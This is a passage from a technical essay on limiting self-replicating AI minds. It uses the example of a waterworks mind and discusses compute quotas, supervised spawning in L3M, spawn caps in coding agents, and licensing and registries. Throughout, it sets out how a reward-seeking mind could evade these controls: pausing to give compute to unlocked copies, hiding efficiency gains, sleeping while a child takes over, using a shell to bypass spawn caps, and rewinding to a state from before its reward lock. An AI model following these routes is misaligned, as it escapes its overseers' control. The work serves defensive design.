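The American company General Magic faced the problem of multiplying agents in the 1990s. Its programming language, Telescript, was for mobile agents, programs that travel between computers to run errands such as buying theatre tickets. These agents could create other agents and send out clones of themselves. In a message that Johnson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list as *Info on Telescript*, Ashley McClenaghan wrote that a secure permit system was crucial to stop agents from creating "a crash-limited number of clones of themselves".

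General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995) sets out what a permit could contain. These parts bear most directly on creating new processes:

| Part of the permit | What it controls |
|---|---|
| canCreate | whether the process may create another process |
| canSend | whether it may create clones and send them elsewhere |
| age | how many seconds it may exist |
| extent | how much memory it may occupy |
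| charges | how many teleclicks, Telescript's unit of cost, it may run up |
| priority | its priority, from −20 to 20 |

A new process couldn't receive a more generous permit than its maker's. But only the allowance for charges followed the conservation rule, so the maker had to give up whatever it gave the new process. The other limits applied to each process separately. An agent allowed one megabyte of memory could create ten agents with a megabyte each, as long as it had enough teleclicks. The system could charge teleclicks for memory by the second, which might still limit the total.

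The limit on age had a larger gap. Each process's age counted from its own creation, so an agent with a one-hour limit could create a successor in its fifty-ninth minute and give it a full hour. The successor could do the same, and the line could continue until its teleclicks ran out. Sharma and Shah's rule about end times closes this gap by requiring a child to stop when its parent's authority expires.

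A permit could also leave a resource unlimited. General Magic treated "unlimited" as larger than any number, so a process with a limit couldn't create one without a limit. But a process with unlimited charges could create others like it without reducing its own allowance. The conservation rule has the same weakness, because it limits a family only if the first mind's allowance is finite.

The system terminated any process that used up its permit. White (1996), in *Mobile Agent White Paper*, shows how an agent could prepare for this. His example is a shopping agent that travels to a warehouse and waits for a price to fall. Before leaving, it gives itself a temporary permit for 90% of its time and computation. If it exceeds this permit, the system notifies it but doesn't destroy it, so it can use the remaining 10% to get home.

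### Ethereum gas

Ethereum is a public network of computers that jointly run programs and keep a shared record of the results. Every operation uses some gas, and each transaction has a fixed supply. One program can call another, or create a new one, and pass on some of its gas. According to RareSkills' *EIP-150 and the 63/64 Rule for Gas*, a guide for programmers, a program could originally pass on all its gas, and a separate rule limited chains of calls to a depth of 1,024.

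*EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) changed this. A program with N units of gas available must now keep at least N/64 of them, rounded down, when it calls or creates another program. With 6,400 units, it can pass on up to 6,300. After k levels, at most (63/64)ᵏ of the original gas remains, which is about 21% after 100 levels and less than 0.5% after 340. Calls also use gas, and Buterin put the practical limit at around 340 levels.

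A host could borrow this rule for minds so that a maker always kept enough computation to supervise or stop what it made. A limit of 63/64 would do little to restrain a single unlocked copy, since a maker with 120 units could pass on 118. If the host let a maker pass on only a tenth, a child would get at most 12 units and a grandchild 1.2. This lower limit would rule out both a full-speed copy and an honest successor of the same size.

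*EIP-150* mostly changes how much gas operations cost. Attackers had slowed the network with operations that cost little gas but made computers read a lot of data from disk, so Buterin raised the gas cost of looking up an account's balance from 20 to 400 and of a call from 40 to 700. A quota on minds would also depend on how much of the quota each operation used. If the host counted arithmetic properly but counted memory reads too low, the mind could design an unlocked mind that mostly looked up stored answers, and run far more of it than the quota was meant to allow.

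Memory complicates the pricing further. Ethereum charges for memory under a separate formula, which together with the 63/64 rule makes it very hard to work out how much memory a transaction might need. *EIP-7686*, a proposal to simplify this, would limit a transaction with N units of gas to N bytes of memory. A host that metered operations and memory separately would need a similar guarantee before it could calculate how many minds a quota allowed.

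### When the allowance runs out

Telescript destroyed an agent that had used up its allowance. Concordat stops the run but lets the application continue the conversation later. When a nested program runs out, Ethereum undoes what it did, as RareSkills explains. Undoing a mind's work would be little use against an unlocked mind that had already received its reward, and it couldn't reverse physical effects, such as the release of water from a reservoir.

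Destroying a mind has its own drawbacks. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that ending an agent can throw away learned strategies, knowledge of its situation and half-finished plans. He also argues that killing an agent after it passes a limit may be too late, because it may already have run up a large bill or done something irreversible. He wants systems to predict overruns and intervene before they happen, and agents to simplify their work as their budgets run low.

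Pausing a digital mind seems better than destroying it or undoing its work, because the host keeps the mind's state and can resume it after someone finds out where the computation went. A quota set as a rate is gentler still, because a mind that reaches the limit only has to wait for the next second. But a mind in charge of pumps may not be able to wait safely, so the host might set aside a reserve for essential work, like the shopping agent's 10%.

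Foster's advice to let agents plan around their budgets carries some risk here. The waterworks mind can budget sensibly only if it knows how much compute it has left, but an unlocked mind with that knowledge would also know how much it could use without attracting attention.

### Twenty units to spare

Suppose the waterworks mind needs 100 units of computation a second to run at normal speed, and its quota is 120. The designers left the other 20 for pump controllers and other helpers, but the mind could use them to run a full unlocked copy of itself at one-fifth speed, or four pared-down reward-seeking minds at full speed if each needs 5 units.

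The mind can also free up computation by slowing down or pausing. If it runs at a fraction s of its normal speed, it uses 100s units and leaves 120 − 100s, which is enough to run a full copy at (1.2 − s) times normal speed.

| Maker's speed | Units left | Speed of one full copy | Or small minds at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Half | 70 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Paused | 120 | 1.2 | 24 |

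The maker's speed and the full copy's speed always add up to 1.2, so the maker loses one second of running time for every extra second the copy gets.

Whether the maker would accept this trade depends on how much it values the copy's reward. In the earlier example, the maker's own future was worth 6 and that of an unlocked copy at normal speed was worth 10, multiplied by a weight w between 0 and 1. If reward builds up in proportion to running time, and the copy costs nothing else, the maker's total is

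6s + 10w(1.2 − s)

The maker benefits from slowing down if 10w is greater than 6, so w has to be above 0.6. A maker that regards the copy as itself has a w of 1. It gets 6 + 2 = 8 if it runs at normal speed beside the slow copy, and 12 if it pauses and gives the copy all the compute.

The small minds change the result a lot. If each of them also has a future worth 10, the four that fit beside the maker add 40w. If the maker pauses, 24 fit, and they are worth 240w. Pausing is then better whenever 240w is greater than 6 + 40w, which is true for any w above 0.03. A maker might care much less about a pared-down mind than about a full copy, because it would have less reason to regard the small mind as itself. But the quota removes the temptation to pause only if the maker cares very little about the small minds.

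The quota guarantees that the number of unlocked minds, multiplied by the size and speed of each, can't exceed 120 units. A separate limit on memory caps how many can exist at once, even if they run slowly or not at all. The host can enforce both limits without knowing which programs are minds or what any of them wants. Running one mind inside another doesn't get around the quota, because the inner mind's operations are counted as part of the outer process. A mind could still get around it by using machines elsewhere.

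The guarantee is weakest when an unlocked mind can be small. A full copy needs the maker's planner and its models of pumps and weather, but a mind that exists only to receive reward needs hardly any of this. If 0.1 units were enough, 200 such minds would fit in the spare 20 units. How simple a program can be and still count as a mind is unclear, and may depend on what the maker is willing to value. A subagent that helps open the maker's lock could also be small, since it may only have to send one convincing maintenance request.

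A quota does even less to prevent an unlocked successor. When the old mind switches itself off, the successor can use all 120 units and run at slightly more than normal speed. The quota only stops it from growing beyond 120 units.

Because the mind can edit most of itself, it may also learn to run on less compute. If it found a way to do the same work with 60 units instead of 100, its spare compute would grow from 20 units to 60. The host could lower the quota to match, but the mind would then lose compute every time it became more efficient, so it might stop looking for improvements or hide them.

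The designers could make pausing less useful by dividing the quota in two. The mind would have 100 units that only its own process could use, which would lapse if unused, and 20 that it could pass on. Pausing would then free no compute for a copy, unless the mind ran the copy inside its own process. Without this division, the mind could run a copy by pausing for a few hours on quiet nights, so it wouldn't have to neglect the city's water for long.

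### Would scarcity be enough?

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a shortage of affordable computation would keep unlocked minds rare without quotas. Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts AI systems as digital minds, whether or not they are conscious, if they show enough of certain observable traits, such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence. He uses one method to estimate how many such minds people will want, for example as virtual friends, assistants or workers, and a second to estimate how many the world's AI chips could run.

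| Year | Demand, median estimate | Supply, moderate chip growth, 0.01% of computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 1.66 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 2.24 billion |

In each of these years, one ten-thousandth of the available computation would more than meet the median demand. Shiller concludes that computation is unlikely to be a hard limit, and that people's interest in digital minds and comfort with them will matter more.

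These numbers are very uncertain. The top of Shiller's range for demand in 2030 is 2.26 billion, almost 470 times the median. The supply figures also assume that each mind needs about as much computation as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. If a mind that could run a waterworks needed a thousand times as much, the same chips would support 532,000 minds in 2035 instead of 532 million, and chips might be scarce after all.

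Even so, human demand, the limit that Shiller expects to matter most, wouldn't apply to unlocked minds. His estimates assume that people will build digital minds to meet human needs. A reward-seeking mind that makes unlocked copies would have a reason to keep making them long after people had all the virtual friends they wanted.

Scarcity would still make a copy more expensive to build and run, and it might give the machine's owner a reason to investigate unexplained use. Both effects would weaken as computation became cheaper, whereas a quota of 120 units would stay the same at any price. A shortage also would not take away computation that a mind already had. The waterworks mind could still pause itself and run a copy on the units that the city had bought to keep the pumps running.

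## Supervised creation of new processes

A quota only limits how much computation a mind's descendants can use. To control what they are like, the host has to examine each new process before it runs. Supervised creation makes this possible, because a mind has to ask the host to start every process.

Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon built L3M, which supervises language-model agents in this way. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so they could prove some properties of the code that actually runs. L3M's harness, the part that turns a model's requests into actions, does the job of a host. L3M's agents work on software projects and have no reward component to lock, so L3M is evidence about digital minds only by analogy.

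### One spawn request

Suppose the waterworks mind runs on a host built like L3M and wants a subagent to search for leaks. The request goes through these steps:

1. The mind asks for a child and states the grant and budget that the child should have.
2. The host looks up the mind's own grant in a ledger that the mind can't write to, so the mind can't overstate its permissions.
3. The host compares the two grants one permission at a time, including which files the child could change, which network addresses it could reach, whom it could write to and whether it could spawn.
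4. If the child's grant exceeds the mind's in any respect, the host refuses the whole request. It also refuses if the budget is larger than what the mind has left.
5. Otherwise, the host adds the child to the ledger with the mind as its parent. The child's name extends the parent's, as in "waterworks/leaks".
6. The host starts the child and creates a token for each permission in its grant. The child's tools can't touch a file or the network without the matching token.
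7. When the child's work is over, the host retires it by deleting its working folder and its grant, so nothing can run as that child again. If the child has descendants, the host retires them first, starting with the youngest generation.

The host could instead trim an excessive request and start the child with what was left, but L3M never does this. Trimming can work when a child asks for too much network access, because the child can run without it, but trimming can't add a missing reward lock.

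L3M names the budget "fuel" and measures it in calls to a language model. A parent lends fuel to its child and gets it back when the host retires the child. A host for digital minds would have to lend something like processor time instead.

The right to spawn has three levels. An agent set to *off* can't create children. An agent set to *drive* can create children, but the host retires them as soon as the call that started them returns. An agent set to *persist* can create children that keep running after the call returns. These levels are part of the grant, so an agent at *drive* can't create a child at *persist*.

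The leak search probably needs only *drive*, while pump controllers that run all night need *persist*. *Drive* also makes it harder for a mind to install a successor, because no child outlasts the call that started it. Even at *persist*, the host would retire a successor along with its maker if the maker was its parent. But the maker could sleep instead of retiring, since L3M's agents can sleep until something wakes them. A waterworks mind that slept while its child ran the pumps would effectively have installed a successor.

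### What the L3M proofs cover

Eisenach and colleagues proved theorems about particular checks in the harness. Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies proofs, confirmed each property below within the limits shown.

| Property | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A child's grant doesn't exceed its parent's when it starts | One decision to admit a child | Later changes to the grant |
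| Every descendant's grant stays within the first agent's | Every ledger that the agents themselves could write | Changes by a person, and access to each ancestor's own branches and mail |
| No agent can issue a grant to itself | The same ledgers | Agents with an unrestricted shell, which could edit the ledger directly |
| The host creates tokens only for permissions in the grant | The creation of tokens | Forged tokens, which checks on the source code are meant to prevent |
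| A family's budget stays within the first agent's | One batch of loans | Later loans and repayments |
| A program that an agent writes uses only approved parts | The parts that the program names directly | Lean's loading process and the code behind the approved parts |

The simplest version of the theorem about descendants is false. A child gets access to its parent's own branches, which hold the parent's work. The parent's stored grant doesn't list those branches, so the child can exceed that grant after one generation. The team disproved the simplest version with this counterexample and then proved a weaker theorem that allows for the extra access.

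The weaker theorem also doesn't guarantee that a descendant's permissions stay within those of *every* ancestor. Suppose agent A can use the network and creates B without network access, and B creates C. A can later give C network access because L3M checks the new grant against A's permissions, not B's. C then has a permission that its parent B lacks, but none that A lacks.

The budget theorem applies the conservation rule to a single batch of loans. If a parent with a limit of 100 calls lends 30 to one child and 20 to another, it has at most 50 left. Suppose the first child makes 25 calls and retires, and the parent then lends to a third child. If the host returned all 30 calls to the parent, the family could use 25 of them twice. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that covering a whole run would take a further proof about later loans, returns and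 updates.

The L3M paper doesn't claim that the system is safe as a whole. It argues that the separate checks work together but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't prove that a malicious program can't affect the host while Lean is loading it. The argument for confinement doesn't cover an agent with an unrestricted shell. If nobody sets a fuel limit, the only limit on a session's spending is the model provider's bill. The theorems concern what an agent is able to do, so they would also hold for an agent that used its permissions badly.

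The proofs also depend on software that the team didn't verify, including the Lean compiler, six small files of C code and the Linux kernel. Linux is much bigger than the operating system that Anderson considered far too big to be a checking mechanism. A mind that found a fault in Linux might get past the spawn check without contradicting any of the theorems.

### Spawn limits in current agent software

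Widely used agent software has simpler limits, which changed several times in 2026. The table gives the defaults.

| Software | Levels of subagents | Subagents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, May and June 2026 | 1 | 6 per session |
| Codex, later documentation | No longer listed | Chosen by the software |
| Claude Code, June 2026 | 5 | No session-wide cap |
| Claude Code, July 2026 | 1 | 20 per session |
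| Claude Code, latest documentation | 3 | 20 per session |
| OpenClaw, latest documentation | 5 | 5 per agent |

In OpenAI's *Subagents*, the settings for Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed six open threads, each running one agent, and one level of subagents. OpenAI advised users to keep to one level unless they specifically needed more, because deeper nesting could turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of new agents. OpenAI has since renamed the thread cap and removed the depth setting from its list, and Codex now chooses the number of threads if the user doesn't.

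Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally didn't let subagents create other subagents. In June 2026, Anthropic allowed nesting up to five levels deep. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that a July release turned nesting off again by default and added a cap of 20 agents. Without the cap, a single message could start any number of agents. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* now lists a default nesting limit of three levels.

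According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), an agent that reaches a limit does the work itself or asks the user to raise the setting. A digital mind could likewise ask its engineers to raise its limit, so the limit holds only as long as the people who control it refuse.

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant. By default, each of its agents can have five active children, as OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains. This cap applies to each parent separately, so it doesn't keep the whole tree small. If every agent has five children, there are 5 agents in the first generation, 25 in the second and 125 in the third. That makes 155 subagents after three levels, even though no agent has exceeded its cap. OpenClaw's default of five levels allows

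5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

subagents at once. Users can raise the cap to 20 children per agent, and the total for five levels is then almost 3.4 million. OpenClaw has a separate limit on how many children can run at the same time, but each parent gets its own allowance, so this limit multiplies in the same way.

A quota that each child draws from its parent's would limit the tree, as would a cap on the whole session. But Claude Code's cap blocks only subagents created with the main spawning tool. If an agent resumes a finished subagent, that subagent takes up a place without any check, so more than 20 can run at once. Sessions in ultracode mode are exempt. A session can also create any number of subagents in total, as long as they don't all run at once. These gaps may matter little for controlling costs, but a host for digital minds would need to close them to meet Anderson's condition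 that the system always invokes the check.

A host must also be able to stop a process and all its descendants. When an OpenClaw user cancels an agent's work, the software also cancels the agent's descendants. If some of them don't stop during a reset, OpenClaw reports a failure and leaves the conversation in place so the user can find the remaining tasks. In some Claude Code configurations, a background subagent can keep running after the subagent that created it has stopped. An unlocked mind could likewise keep running on a host for minds after its maker had stopped.

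### Permissions pass down, but locks may not

A child process can receive only permissions that its parent has, which blocks one way of opening the reward lock. The waterworks mind has no permission to write to its own reward component, so it can't create a subagent that does. Similarly, if the mind can't send maintenance requests, its subagent can't send a false one to get the lock opened.

The same rule does not affect the subagent's own reward system. A subagent with no network, no files and no right to spawn processes passes the comparison even if its reward component is a single line that returns 1 every day. Permissions govern what a process can do to things outside it, so the host can enforce them without understanding the process, but whether a mind has a working reward lock depends on what is inside it.

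Current agent software deliberately lets a child agent use a different model or follow different instructions from its parent. An L3M agent has a persona, a set of files that hold its instructions, personality and lasting memories. Each agent can edit its own copy, and the spawn check compares grants but not personas. In Codex, a subagent inherits its parent's access restrictions, but users can give it a different model and different instructions. Claude Code also allows this, which is useful when a cheaper model can do a simple search. A language model's instructions are the closest equivalent here to a reward system, because they shape what the agent pursues.

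Claude Code also lets a user who starts a session with a coordinating agent limit the types of subagent that agent can create, for example to "worker" and "researcher". But Anthropic notes that the software ignores a similar list in the definition of a worker, so a worker that is allowed to create subagents can create other types. A host that checked locks only in the first generation would leave the same gap.

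Two existing features are closer to an inherited lock. An L3M agent can set a vigil, a condition that the harness watches for, waking the agent when it is met. A parent can pin a vigil on its child, and Eisenach and colleagues proved that the child's model can't cancel or change it. This shows that a host can protect part of an agent from the agent itself. But the parent chooses whether to pin the vigil, so a parent that wants an unlocked child would leave the lock out.

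Some Claude Code settings come from the user instead. In non-interactive sessions, the user can add the same text to every subagent's instructions, including those of subagents created by other subagents. Another setting makes nearly all subagents use one model. Both settings exempt forks, which copy their parent's conversation and keep its instructions and model. A host could similarly add a standard lock to every new mind, so that no parent could leave it out. This would be much harder than adding text, because the lock would have to work with whatever planner the parent had designed.

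### A lock field in the grant

Suppose the grant had an extra field that listed a mind's locks. Let P be the set of permissions and L the set of locks. The host would admit a child only if

P(child) ⊆ P(parent) and L(parent) ⊆ L(child)

A child could then have fewer permissions than its parent but not fewer locks. The host can easily compare their lists of locks, but it must also verify that the child actually has the locks on its list.

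The field would need several entries to rule out tricks that a single "locked" or "unlocked" entry would miss. The waterworks mind could give its child a reward component that always returns 1 and then lock that component, which would protect the fault from correction. Or the child could carry an exact copy of the original component while its planner took its scores from somewhere else.

| Entry | What it is meant to prevent | Who could supply it |
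|---|---|---|
| The exact reward component | A component that always returns 1 | The host identifies it and compares it with the designers' approved list |
| The component's sources of information | A correct component connected to fake meters | The host, for connections it controls |
| The parts of the mind that use the score | A planner that ignores the component | The licensing authority |
| The processes that may write to the component | Edits by the mind or its relatives | The host |
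| The people who may change the component | False maintenance updates | The designers |
| The locks that the mind's own children need | An unlocked grandchild | The designers |

The host could identify the reward component by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the component's contents that changes if anyone edits them. L3M uses fingerprints to control some of the instructions for building software. A person reads and approves the instructions, and the harness stores the fingerprint of the approved version. If an agent edits the file afterwards, the approval no longer applies.

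The parent shouldn't fill in the field, because it may want an unlocked child. In OpenClaw, the host records which session created a subagent and whether the request came from the owner, and agents can't supply these facts themselves. In L3M, the harness writes the sender's name on messages between agents, rejects some false claims, and passes on other details only as hints. The waterworks mind could describe the child it wanted, but the host would treat that description as a claim to check.

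The entry about the parts that use the score is the hardest to fill in. The host can see which memory the planner reads, but a planner might read the approved score and then give it no weight. The licence check has to establish that the score guides the mind's choices, and the host could only record the result.

Designers would also have to decide what happens to existing minds when the requirements change. In OpenClaw, a subagent keeps some of the permissions it was created with even if the rules change later, but a new depth limit also applies to existing subagents. New lock requirements should likewise apply to existing minds. If the designers found a fault in an approved reward component and removed it from their list, the host would need to deal with the minds that already had it.

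An honest child process may need a different reward component from its parent's. A subagent that searches for leaks might do better if it were rewarded for finding leaks rather than for the amount of clean water that reached people's homes. The designers could approve a component for each kind of work, but the rule that a child must keep all its parent's locks would then have to allow approved substitutes.

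The field also needs a value for programs that aren't minds, such as a pump timer, which has no reward system. A parent trying to create an unlocked mind would have a reason to falsely claim that value for it.

### What counts as spawning

In L3M, agents are clearly distinct from scripts because they think by calling a language model. Agents can write programs and use them as tools. These programs can read files, fetch web pages and create subagents through the usual spawn check, but they can't call a language model directly, so a program that creates no subagents isn't an agent. However, a digital mind might do all its thinking in ordinary software, in which case any sufficiently large script could contain a mind.

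The host could stop minds from running arbitrary scripts, but this might make them much less useful. Eisenach and colleagues tested an L3M agent on 37 computing tasks, with three attempts at each. Its success rate was 41.7% when it could use a shell, which runs arbitrary commands, and 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or limit in advance. A shell can also let an agent get around limits on spawning. For example, a Claude Code agent with the necessary permissions might start a separate session by entering the same command a person would use, and the cap on its spawning tool wouldn't count that session.

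Training a model creates a different problem. Suppose the waterworks mind trains a neural network to operate valves and saves it as a file of numbers, which doesn't start a process. The host could check the network when another program loads the file, but by then the network has already run many times during training, and has received rewards if the training used them. A mind that wanted an unlocked copy to enjoy perfect scores could give it those scores during training and then delete the file.

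L3M's treatment of software builds suggests a partial answer. One agent can build a program but not run it, while another can run that exact version but not change it. A host could likewise separate training a network from using it, and require a licence to go from one to the other. But building software can itself run code, so Eisenach and colleagues put the build in its own restricted environment. Training runs the new network far more extensively, so the host would have to treat the *start* of training as spawning whenever the result might be a mind. That may be difficult to predict, because the same method can produce a simple valve controller or something much more capable.

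A restarted backup counts as a new mind under the guarantee, but a mind that pauses for maintenance shouldn't need a new licence every time it wakes. L3M distinguishes between sleeping, forking and rewinding. A sleeping agent resumes where it stopped. A fork starts a new agent from an earlier point in another agent's history, with a grant no wider than the original's. A rewind returns an existing agent to an earlier point without creating a new agent.

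Rewinding a mind to an earlier saved state could bring back a version from before its reward lock existed, without adding a new mind to the ledger. The host could therefore treat a restarted mind as the same one only if it continues from its latest saved state and no other instance is running, and require a new check otherwise. OpenClaw treats old subagents similarly. If a subagent's session predates the software's full records of parentage, it can run but can't access private memory until its parent creates it again. A host for minds could be stricter and refuse to run any stored mind without a record of its locks.

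A planning routine can gradually grow into an agent. The waterworks mind might start with a routine that compares pump schedules and picks the best. It could give the routine a memory that lasts between runs, then let it choose its own subgoals, and finally let it revise the rule it uses to score plans. Each change affects only a part that the mind is allowed to edit. By the end, there may be a second agent inside the first, with an unlocked reward system. Supervising requests to spawn processes wouldn't reveal this form of nested execution, because the mind never made such a request.

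Regular checks could catch some of these changes. L3M rechecks an agent's programs each time it loads them, so an edited program has to pass again, but these checks only limit what the program can reach. To detect a new mind, the host would need a threshold, such as lasting memory, the ability to choose subgoals or a scoring rule that the program can change. A changeable scoring rule seems closest to what a reward lock is meant to control, but a routine with a fixed rule that always returned 1 would go undetected. If the host counted every scoring rule as a reward system, most pump planners would need a lock.

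The host could avoid deciding every case by restricting all programs that don't have a lock. Each would get a small quota and no right to spawn, and it would stop when the call that started it returned, as under L3M's *drive* level. Most helpers could work within these limits. A pump timer that had to run all night could go through a check, which should be quick for such a simple program. An unlocked mind could still pass as an ordinary program, but only if it were small and short-lived. The waterworks mind might create one if it placed enough value on the reward of a mind that small.

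## Licensing new minds and recording them in an outside registry

The host leaves the licensing authority to judge whether the locked score will guide a new mind's planner. Nobody licenses digital minds today. The closest existing mechanisms are certificates and identifiers for AI agents, and the closest moral debate is about whether human parents should need a licence.

### One mind from application to revocation

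Suppose the waterworks mind wants a permanent subagent to manage the city's reservoirs. It sends the authority the new mind's complete program and a list of the quota and permissions the job needs. The authority examines the program and runs it in a simulated waterworks. If the new mind passes, the authority signs a licence and adds an entry to the registry.

| Field | Entry for the reservoir mind | What could go wrong without it |
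|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that no other mind has | Two copies could share one licence |
| Maker | The waterworks mind | Nobody would know who built a faulty mind |
| Lineage | The maker's own maker, and so on back to the first minds | An inspector who found one unlocked mind couldn't trace its relatives |
| Version | The program's fingerprint at the last check | Someone could swap the program after the check |
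| Lock | The reward component's fingerprint, its sources of information and who may change it | An inspector wouldn't know what to look for |
| Licence expiry | A date 30 days away | A licence granted by mistake would last forever |

When the host starts the reservoir mind, it calculates the program's fingerprint itself and compares it with the entry. It also checks the authority's signature and the expiry date, and makes sure no other instance is running under the same identifier. Inspectors re-examine the mind from time to time. If they find the lock has failed, the authority revokes the licence and the host pauses the mind.

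The check at start-up is needed because someone could attach a genuine licence to the wrong program. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for current AI systems and describes three attacks on them: altering an identifier on its way to the recipient, forging one in somebody else's name, and using a genuine one for a different system. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with alteration and forgery. The third attack is the most useful to a maker that wants an unlocked mind, because the maker could get a licence for a sound reservoir mind and then start something else. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a defence that treats the program itself as the identity and uses cryptographic proofs to show which program ran.

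A fingerprint of the whole program doesn't suit a mind that may edit everything except its lock, because its first edit changes the fingerprint. The authority could require a new check after every edit, but that would end most self-improvement. It could instead fingerprint only the reward component and its connections, but then the planner could change after passing the check. A compromise would be to allow edits up to some limit and then require a new inspection. Records also fall out of date when nobody has to update them. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system's properties.

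### Why the registry must be out of reach

If the waterworks mind could write to the registry, it could add an entry for an unlocked copy. It could also replace the fingerprint of its own approved reward component with the fingerprint of one that always returns 1, and an inspector who compared the mind with its entry would find that they matched. Or it could erase its link to a faulty child, so that an inspector who caught the child wouldn't think to examine its maker.

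The authority's signing key needs the same protection, since anyone who has it can issue licences. L3M's agents can't write to its ledger of parentage, but a registry for minds would be safer on a separate machine, so that a mind that broke into its host wouldn't also gain control of the registry. The waterworks mind might also try to block messages from the registry, so the host shouldn't treat missing messages as permission to keep a mind running.

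There are also reasons to restrict who can read the registry. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and incident reports could reveal who uses an AI system even if the identifier doesn't, and that governments could force companies to hand over users' names. With a full list of minds and their locks, an attacker would also know which minds shared a weakness. Chan and colleagues suggest showing each party only what it needs. A host might learn only that a licence is valid, while an inspector could see the whole lineage.

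### What a check can establish

The authority would like to know whether a new mind will always behave as a locked mind should. Rice's theorem, which the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a general procedure for this. The theorem covers properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

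The proof can be adapted to minds. Suppose the authority had a perfect inspector, which could take any program and always report correctly whether the program would stay faithful to its locked score. Now take any ordinary program P, which may finish eventually or may run forever. The waterworks mind could use P to build a new mind as follows:

1. The new mind manages the reservoirs exactly as a sound mind would.
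2. Every second, it also carries out one more step of P.
3. If P ever finishes, its planner stops using the locked score and gives every plan full marks.

This mind stays faithful if and only if P runs forever. By inspecting the mind, the perfect inspector could therefore determine whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect inspector can't exist.

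The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In principle, an inspector could follow a real machine through all its possible states, but a machine with one megabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 million of them. A short licence also helps in theory, because the authority then needs to predict only 30 days of behaviour. But if the reservoir mind receives one meter reading a day, and each reading can take 1,000 values, there are 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of readings, and the authority can test only a tiny sample of them. If a mind abandons its locked score on one simulated day in a million, chosen at random, a test of 10,000 days has about a 1% chance of catching it.

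The authority can still judge particular minds correctly. A simple pump timer may be easy to judge, and an inspector that can answer "unsure" never has to guess. If the authority refuses every mind it is unsure about, it can avoid licensing unlocked minds, but it will turn away some sound ones.

### Designs, modules and proofs

The authority could license only designs that it already understands. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) discusses a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties that distrust each other build to enforce an agreement. If the parties build the bot together, the more skilled one may hide a flaw that the other can't detect. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled party should design the bot and the more skilled one should inspect and accept it. Here, the authority would design the reservoir mind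 and the waterworks mind would decide whether to use it. In both cases, however, the less skilled party may be unable to design anything capable enough. The authority would also stop understanding an approved design if the mind were free to rewrite it.

A standard lock module, with a reward component supplied by the authority, would leave more of the design to the applicant. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the host prevents edits to the component instead of predicting them. But this guarantees only that the component stays intact. The planner could still ignore the component's score, and Rice's theorem does apply to predicting whether it will. A fault in the standard module would also affect every mind that had it, though the registry would help the authority find them.

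The applicant could also supply a mathematical proof that its new mind will stay faithful to the score. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, and the authority can refuse anyone who doesn't have one. This suits cases where the applicant is more capable than the authority. The weakness is that the statement proved may not guarantee faithfulness. For example, "The planner never chooses a plan with a lower locked score than another plan it has considered" is precise enough to prove, but a planner could satisfy it by considering only bad plans. If the mind can edit itself, the proof must also cover every later version, or the mind must supply a new proof with each edit. The cryptographic proofs in *Binding Agent ID* wouldn't be enough, because they show that a particular program ran, not that it was sound.

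### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose 10,000 minds apply and 1% of them are unlocked. The test catches 95% of the unlocked minds and wrongly refuses 2% of the others.

| | Licensed | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Sound | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,707 | 293 | 10,000 |

Only about one licensed mind in 1,900 is unlocked. But two-thirds of the refused minds are sound, so a refusal is weak evidence that an applicant is unsound.

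The five unlocked minds may then apply to create more. If each submits 10 unlocked designs over its lifetime, and each design has the same 5% chance of passing, the authority will license an average of 2.5 of the 50. If those minds do the same, the next generation adds 1.25, and the total, including the first five, approaches 10. If each mind submits 20 designs, every generation is as large as the one before. With 40 designs each, every generation is twice as large, growing from 5 to 10 to 20.

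The authority could therefore keep the problem small by limiting how many applications each mind may make, even if it couldn't improve the test. With this test, the limit has to be below 20. If unlocked minds learned from refusals and raised their chance of passing to 20%, the limit would have to be below 5.

### A human signature for every subagent

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol, already implemented in software, for AI agents that spend money on someone's behalf. An agent can request a subagent, but the subagent exists only once the human owner has signed its certificate and spending policy. A parent agent can't approve its own subagent's requests, because they always go to the human. The chain of agents can be at most five levels deep by default, and each subagent's budget comes out of its parent's.

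The certificate contains the agent's identifier and public key, the owner's key, what the agent may do, a fingerprint of its policy, its spending limit per transaction, and the certificate's start and expiry dates. Anyone dealing with the agent can check the owner's signature and the expiry date. The owner authorises an account with certain limits, but the certificate has no field for the agent's program, so a different program could later act through that account. This makes sense for controlling money, because the limits apply whichever program is running. A licence for a mind would also have to identify the program, because the reward lock is part of the program.

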